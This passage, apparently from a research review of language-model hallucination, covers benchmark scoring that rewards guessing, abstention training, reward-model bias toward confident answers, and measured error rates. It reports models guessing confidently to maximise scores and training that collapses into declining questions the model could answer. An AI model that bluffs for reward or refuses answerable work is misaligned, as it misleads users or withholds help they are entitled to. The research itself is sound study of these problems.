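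Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each new text could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But these simple models can infer little, and the judges assessed whether a text was a plausible review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

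### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that errors can come from the way a model combines what it knows. The argument uses the economic theory of auctions, and its comparison with Arrow's theorem on voting is only an analogy. The bidders are parts of the model, such as attention heads, which compete to influence the answer. Karpowicz wants the process to have four properties:

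- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully.
- The parts' charges and credits sum to zero, so that the answer contains no more confidence than they supplied.
- No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

No process can have all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. This follows from a theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. They proved that when a group makes a joint decision, the payments that make honesty everyone's best policy, and so lead to the best decision, generally don't add up to zero.

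The argument depends mostly on the second property, that the accounts must balance. An auctioneer has to cover any shortfall in money, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model. Karpowicz suggests that attention is the quantity that must balance, but doesn't establish that it does. In a separate version of the theorem for transformers, the accounts never balance, but the size of the gap depends on how one divides the model into parts, even though the output stays the same, so the gap can't measure how much of the output is false.

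Extra confidence can also be justified. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One piece of evidence alone would raise that to 80%, and a second, independent piece alone would raise it to 90%. Together they raise it to about 97%. Karpowicz accepts that an answer with excess confidence can be true, and writes that the theorem doesn't prove any output incorrect.

In Karpowicz's own example, a model has information about trade negotiations between two countries but not about their outcome. It can invent an outcome, or it can report the negotiations and add that it doesn't have the result. The second answer is truthful and uses all the information the model has. Its only drawback is that some users may find it less satisfying. Developers might reward invention for that reason, but this doesn't prove that models must invent.

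### Breadth in a system that answers questions

For a question-answering system, breadth can mean the variety of answers it could give to one question or the range of questions it can answer. Variety doesn't help when someone asks for a birthday, because one correct date is enough. It matters more for a request such as "suggest a plot for a novel", which has many good answers and few that could be called false.

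Coverage is the range of questions a system answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their positive result to prompts chosen by the adversary, so the algorithm can't stay on an easy subject. A real system can also abstain, in which case a lack of breadth shows up as "I don't know" rather than a false answer. Undecidable questions separately limit coverage. The theorem on full breadth doesn't determine how much coverage a truthful system must give up, because declining one answerable question is as much a failure of full breadth as declining all of them.

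*On the Limits of Language Generation* mentions a model that only outputs "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates, but nobody would want to use it. A less extreme narrow model can be the right choice for a lawyer, for example, who is better off with no precedent than with an invented one. But a chemist looking for new materials may prefer a model that proposes many formulas, most of them wrong, if a laboratory can test them cheaply.

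A narrow model can also mislead without stating anything false. If someone asks for a medicine's side effects, a model might list only the common ones because it is less sure of the rest. A patient with a rare and dangerous reaction might then not connect it with the medicine. The answer is acceptable only if the model adds that the list may be incomplete.

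## Training and tests that reward guessing

A model that lacks an answer can avoid stating a falsehood by declining, but language models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. The researchers argue that models guess because developers train and select them with tests on which guessing scores better on average than declining. If they are right, people could prevent many false statements by changing how they train and test models.

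### Why guessing beats declining

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this scoring. At least one plausible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it scores more on average than declining. A guess at a birthday scores only 1/365 of a point on average, but over thousands of questions a model that guesses will tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't. The proof also covers models that search the web, since a guess still beats declining whenever the search fails.

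Some human exams deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and declining scores zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score p − L(1 − p) by answering. This is above zero only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of this trade-off in 1970. The table shows a model's expected score from answering at different chances of being right.

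| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It should give an answer that is 80% likely to be right and withhold one that is 60% likely. A grader can create the same incentive without deducting points by awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know", which is more than the 0.6 points that an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn on average.

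### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks, or standard tests, used in influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Match with a reference answer | None |
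| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model grades replies from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give a score of 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, so a wrong guess can earn a point.

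Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This is a poor substitute for counting false statements because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gets every question wrong with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The survey is small and covers benchmarks chosen for their prominence. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of other tests, a few of which accept "I don't know". For example, one test of social bias includes a question about which of two people planted a bomb when the text gives no clue. But developers advertise their models with the prominent benchmarks, so these matter most to an argument about incentives.

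### A check that lowers the headline score

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple method for reducing errors fares when it is scored on accuracy. They tried it with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer.

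The published results give each system's accuracy and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones), so subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, this is 0.71 − 0.43, or 28%. The table shows each figure before and after the check. Because the published scores are rounded, the derived figures may be off by a percentage point or so.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective error |
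|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined often. Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who compared systems by accuracy alone would reject the check. A modest penalty for wrong answers would make it worthwhile. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 19 wrong ones, so the check raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. For GPT-5, which lost 7 and avoided 30, the threshold is about a quarter.

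These results support the claim that developers could avoid many errors now, without new knowledge or changes to the model. But this simple check misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer twice, and between 13% and 37% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. The team repeated the experiment with open rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

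A new comparison of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the clearest effect. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, o4-mini again gave slightly more right answers (20.6% against 16.0%) and far more wrong ones (76.8% against 20.8%). When the instructions made clear that only right answers counted and errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, making it slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its knowledge was the same, so the instructions accounted for the increase in errors. Guessing on another 62% of the questions raised its accuracy by only 6 points, so it had mostly been right to decline them.

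In the main experiment, the check now improved the score of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, it raised GPT-5's net score from 0.18 to 0.30. The improvement of one or two points with no penalty is less impressive, because it came from a different procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers. A developer could also use that procedure on an ordinary accuracy test. The open rubric lets one system switch between the two procedures and do well under both kinds of scoring.

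Even when told the scoring rules, the models guessed too often because they overestimated their chances of being right. In all but one case, they declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Years of right-or-wrong scoring may have produced this overconfidence, but changing a test's scoring does not by itself remove it.

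### Avoidable errors and the lower bound

In its summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This is compatible with the researchers' lower bound, which falls as a model becomes less calibrated.

Suppose the training text always gives a date when it discusses someone's birthday, and a base model was trained on the dates for 80 of the 100 people that users ask about. If the model is calibrated, it gives a date for all 100 and gets nearly all of the other 20 wrong. Post-training then teaches it to say "I don't know" about those 20. Its output no longer matches the training text, which never includes that answer, so its miscalibration rises to about 20 percentage points and the lower bound falls to about zero. Vempala said in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues that post-training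 could in principle reduce errors to zero.

The word "calibration" can be misleading here, because the model with no errors may still judge its own knowledge perfectly. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and declines otherwise. The post-trained model in the example has this property, although it imitates its training text badly.

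However, the model has to recognise which 20 birthdays it hasn't seen, and Guo and Li's theorem limits how well a model with finite memory can do this without also giving up facts it knows. A good scoring rule also allows some errors. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 95% sure of each of 1,000 answers should give all of them, and about 50 will be wrong. Abstention therefore lets developers lower the error rate by having the model answer fewer questions, and the penalty determines how far this trade-off should go.

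### Rewarding abstention in training

Tests influence models indirectly, through the developers who read the scores, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores to train the model directly. In a common version called GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If the grader gives credit only for correct answers, a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so training does not favour declining to answer.

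*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of training that differed only in the score for declining to answer. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Declining scored −1 in the first version and 0 in the second. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieval** | | | |
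| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Declining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Declining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With retrieval** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Declining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Declining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

This is the best evidence that rewards cause guessing, because the model, the algorithm and the questions were the same in both versions. Without retrieval, the model trained with right-or-wrong scoring never declined to answer, and it was wrong more often than before training. A neutral score for declining cut its wrong answers by two-thirds but lowered accuracy by 6 points. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5 7B, with 70.6% wrong under right-or-wrong scoring and 12.9% when declining was scored as neutral.

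Even so, 40% of the answers that the better-trained Llama gave without retrieval were wrong. The scoring allows this because, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. A larger penalty should reduce the share of wrong answers, if the model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

At the other extreme, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an admission of uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. A model could then get a perfect score by declining every question. In practice, training can most easily raise the score with little change to the model by keeping its confident answers and replacing the others with admissions of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and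 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### When training leads to refusing everything

Rewarding abstention can make models decline questions they could have answered, which is a common objection to it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know". Qwen 3 4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined 41% of questions. Granite 3.3 2B declined every question. With a reward of −0.25, Granite had declined only 7%, so a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the exact reward. On open-ended questions, the models declined too rarely, because they so seldom said "I don't know" at first that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

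*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse under the fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on each such group makes the model more likely to abstain. The model can end up abstaining so often that it doesn't recover.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why it is hard to retrain a model that rarely answers. If the model answers a question with probability a, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. At that point, training barely teaches it to answer even the questions it could get right. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour,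 but Che and colleagues prove that the effect of this term contains the same factor, so it shrinks too.

The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the decisions on different questions share a mechanism, so that learning to decline hard questions also suppresses answers to easy ones. It can go unnoticed because the average score rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could demonstrably still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually escaped the collapse, though the researchers ran this test only once.

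One remedy is to make the reward for declining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. If an earlier version of the model got a question right in a share p of its attempts, declining earns 1 − p. For a question it gets right 80% of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and declining earns 0.2. For one it gets right 10% of the time, answering earns 0.1 on average and declining earns 0.9. Another term adjusts the reward if the model declines too much or too little overall. Che and colleagues instead have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The system withholds low-confidence answers only when people use it, so the model never learns to stay silent. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

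### One model for different penalties

A fixed reward teaches a model one threshold, but brainstorming and checking the dose of a medicine require different ones. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model for all thresholds. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model declined about as often whatever the threshold, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty.

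He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to how GRPO adjusts scores. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose a model declines in seven of eight attempts and gives a wrong answer in the other. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. Most groups contain only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty almost never affects training. Che and colleagues found the same flaw and calculated that when a model rarely answers, the adjustment makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50% whatever the developers intended.

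He and colleagues removed the division. This exposed the model to very large penalties at high thresholds, which made training unstable, so they gradually scaled the scores down. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a right answer ends up scoring 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The scaling leaves the threshold itself unchanged. As the target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks.

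An accuracy of 81% is well short of a 90% target, and the shortfall was much larger for obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the model got only about 5% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model with ordinary right-or-wrong training. The new training did make the model decline more, which halved its losses under a scoring rule that penalises errors, but it would have scored better by declining every question. On HotpotQA, which also supplied training questions, the average shortfall was only 1 point. Training for abstention therefore worked best on questions like those in training and worst on rare facts, which are the facts that the statistical lower bound concerns.

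Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence c with each answer. They gave it 2c − c² points if the answer was right and −c² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics alone had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This is limited evidence that judging one's own answers is a separate skill from knowing facts, because a model that is nearly always wrong can achieve a low calibration error by always stating low confidence.

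### People who prefer confident answers

Post-training also relies on people's judgements, which may favour guessing even where no test does. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters comparing two replies mark down refusals and admissions of uncertainty, and often choose a confident, slightly wrong reply over a hedged, accurate one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which users preferred replies that sounded more certain.

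Developers usually turn such judgements into a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will like and scores the language model's output during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on answers with and without an opening expression of uncertainty. A sensible reward model would score a wrong answer higher with a caveat than without one, but all of those tested scored it significantly lower. If this is typical, benchmark penalties would have to compete with a training reward that favours wrong answers stated without caveats.

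Developers can correct this bias, at least partly. The method in *One Bias After Another* reduced it in every reward model tested. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer and uncertain answers when they could not. People's preferences also vary. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. Raters and companies share responsibility for false statements with the people who design tests, because a preference for confidence doesn't make such statements inevitable.

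### Whether changing the tests would change the models

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for errors when they ask a question, so a test without stated scoring is closer to normal use. A model could do well on tests with open rubrics, which state the penalty, and still guess when nobody mentions one. The company deploying a model can put a confidence threshold in its standing instructions, so users need not do so. Tests could also check whether models can judge the stakes themselves. A wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a test could penalise the second more heavily without announcing it. But test designers would have to agree on the size of each penalty, and Kalai and colleagues proposed open rubrics partly because such agreement is unlikely.

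Scoring every reply as right, wrong or declined is also crude, because it has no category for partial answers. Someone who asks for a birthday may find "some time in autumn" useful. A model that learns only to answer in full or decline may stop giving such replies.

The least certain step in the argument is the claim that tests influence what developers do. Kalai and colleagues show that an accuracy test would count against their consistency check, but they do not show that any company has rejected such a method for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, which suggests that a developer who wants fewer errors can accept a lower score. Kalai and colleagues also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while most prominent benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer.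 They reply that scores affect many smaller decisions about data, architecture and algorithms, and that nobody may notice when these decisions favor guessing. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much those decisions add to the error rate.

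## What measured error rates show

If a lower bound on false statements were already limiting the models people use, their error rates should stop falling at some level above zero while the models improve in other ways. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because tests differ in which questions they ask, what they count as an error and how they treat abstentions. A trend is therefore meaningful only within one version of one test.

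### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the most useful test for following errors over time, because Artificial Analysis has run it on well over a hundred models and counts abstentions separately. Jackson and colleagues describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, dropped ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models. One question asks which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

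The model answers without a search engine or other tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance but adds that the answer "could have been" one of two people counts as not attempted, so a model can avoid an incorrect grade by hedging.

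GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered 61.6% of the questions correctly. Its guess rate was near 50%, so it answered about half of the other 38.4% incorrectly, or about 19% of all questions.

The table uses figures that Jackson and colleagues published for the original version in early 2026. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Right | Guess rate | Wrong (error rate) | Net score |
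|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 46% | 61% | 33% | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44% | 80% | 45% | −1 |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38% | 51% | 32% | 6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41% | 82% | 49% | −8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (with reasoning) | 17% | 26% | 22% | −4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 99% | 91% | −83 |
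| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 32% | −31 |

The error rate depends greatly on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was wrong only slightly more than half as often because it declined more. Of the two small Gemma models, the one with 4 billion parameters answered more questions correctly than the one with 270 million, but it also made nearly three times as many false statements because it almost never declined.

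The error rate of OpenAI's models fell from 49% for GPT-5 to 32% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 45% for GPT-5.2. Part of the rise may come from running GPT-5.2 at a higher effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 answered 38% of the questions correctly and 38% incorrectly, so the extra reasoning produced more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A fixed limit on what models can know would not make error rates fall and then rise.

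Models with the same error rate can also differ greatly in how reliable their answers are. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both wrong on 22% of the questions, but Gemini got three times as many right. When Haiku gave a definite answer, it was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 29% for Gemini.

Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test began in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. A few months later the best net score was 33. Grading does affect scores, but it can explain very little of this gain. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both rose from 39% to 41% accuracy over the same period. A change of grader may explain this, since Artificial Analysis had already replaced the original grading model before it switched again in August 2026.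 Artificial Analysis (2026) said the August change had a small effect.

In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models scored lower on the new version even though they had not become worse. The firm also compared net scores on its published and private questions. The average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published answers.

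On version 1.1, the most accurate models still guess often. According to Artificial Analysis, the three highest accuracies belong to three effort settings of Claude Fable 5.2, each of which answered 12% or 13% of questions incorrectly and declined to answer fewer than that.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have guess rates of about 4%, so each was wrong on at most about 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. The three Fable settings have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini setting can have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Each must therefore have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of them, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

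A very small model can also have a low error rate. LFM3-1.7B had a guess rate of 8%, so it made fewer false statements than Fable 5.2. It probably knows few of the answers, since models of about its size got 7% or less right on the easier original version. A model therefore doesn't need much knowledge to decline to answer.

The guess rate is a poor measure of progress because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its guess rate is 12 out of the 21 it didn't get right, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, its guess rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though it makes no new errors.

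This affects the firm's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and a low guess rate a weight of 5%. In the example, the model gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for its guess rate, so learning a fact lowers its overall score. The formula discourages guessing, which most prominent tests do not, but a penalty based on the error rate would do so without this side effect.

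### Long answers with citations

People often ask language models for explanations, not single facts, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model reads each answer and writes a follow-up question, until the tested model has given three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

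For the first three subjects, a program splits each answer into separate claims and checks a sample of five. It searches for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim fails if either condition is not met. One failed claim cited a real paper about the SimpleQA test but described the test's questions as time-sensitive, although according to the paper their answers should not change over time.

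In programming, the checker instead reads the whole answer and fails it if the answer installs, imports or calls software that does not exist. The programming figures are therefore shares of answers, while the other figures are shares of claims. The table shows results without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
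| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |

These rates may be less alarming than they look, because many of the failed claims could be true. A correct statement about a cancer drug fails if the model attributes it to a guideline that doesn't include it. Only the attribution is false in that case, which matters a great deal to a lawyer but less to someone who only wants to know how the drug works. The questions are also deliberately hard. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

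Most failures were errors about what a source contains. On the research questions, 28% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a faulty reference, and 74% had content that the source didn't support. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. This fits Kalai and Vempala's view that titles are rarely singletons.

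Errors became more common in later answers wherever the model had to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, probably because the model reads and builds on its own earlier text. In programming, the error rate fell because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. A test with only one question per conversation misses both effects.

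More reasoning did not consistently lower the failure rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium effort and 26% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every effort level. Both models made more claims at higher effort, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined questions about the invented works more often and made more things up about the real ones. A model may have seen an obscure painter's name a few times without learning much about the painter's work, and that is enough to make the question look answerable. A test that used only invented names would miss these errors.

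HalluHard covers models up to early 2026 and shows no levelling off in error rates by then. Averaged over the four subjects, the error rate fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2, and to 54% when GPT-5.2 used reasoning. The lowest rate with web search was about 30%.

### Easy questions asked many times

Models also make mistakes on questions that need no obscure knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different names, wording or images.

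Four people tried one question from each family, and the researchers kept only families where at least three of the four answered correctly. People still got 9% of these questions wrong, mostly through slips such as leaving out a letter.

Each model answered every question six times without tools. The main score for a family of four questions is the chance that a model would be right every time if it attempted each question four times. If it got one of its six attempts at a question wrong, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the mistake. One mistake in 24 attempts therefore lowers a family's score from 100% to 33%.

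| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 | Right on at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

Kelly and colleagues call the score for all 16 attempts a "reliability floor". They mean a measured level of consistency, which later models can raise, not a proved lower bound on errors.

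They conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, since the twelve best models solved at least 99.3% of the families at least once. This is a weak test, because one success on the easiest of four questions is enough. Results for single questions are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on one attempt, and at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of the questions. Retrying hardly helped, so nearly all its errors were on questions it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the main score came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts.

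Different companies' models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The 18 models made only 11 errors on the other three versions combined.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or mistaking a direction. In another 8%, the model either overlooked a changed detail in a riddle and answered the well-known version, or accepted a false premise. Additional reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its main score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

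These errors do not fit the statistical lower bound well, because everything a model needs is usually in the question or picture. The tasks also take little computation. A model could still decline to answer when it can't see a picture clearly, but it gave a definite answer in 96% of the attempts that graders marked wrong.

All the models answered the same questions, so comparing newer models with older ones is informative. Wrong answers fell from 12.2% of attempts for Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.9% for Fable 5.2, and from 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra to 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed on it.

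### Developers' own figures

Companies also publish error rates from internal tests, often with too little detail for anyone else to interpret them. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the figure had changed to 2% by late that afternoon. By the following evening it was 4.2% again. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

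OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of each model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. If this applies to the hallucination test, the difference between 2% and 4.2% is within that normal variation. But the revision changes the comparison customers see, from Astra hallucinating about a third as often as Sol to about a fifth as often.

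OpenAI publishes a technical document called a system card with each model. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. If there were 500 questions, for example, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about 1.8 percentage points either way from sampling error alone.

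A reader could therefore find four different numbers for GPT-6 Astra: 2% and 4.2% from OpenAI, and an error rate of about 19% and a guess rate of about 50% on AA-Omniscience. The gap for GPT-5 is even wider. Fan and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the questions in AA-Omniscience and failed on 72% in HalluHard. All of these figures can be correct because each measures something different. A company that wants to know how often a model will mislead its customers has to test it on the questions those customers ask.

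### How a floor would appear in the data

A single measured error rate can't show that a floor exists, but it limits how high one could be. Two Gemini 4 settings were wrong on at most about 4% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, so no floor above about 4% applies to every model that may decline those questions. A program that always declines would make no errors, which lowers the limit to zero. If overall error rates stopped falling, that would therefore be weak evidence of a floor, because developers might have chosen to let their models keep guessing.

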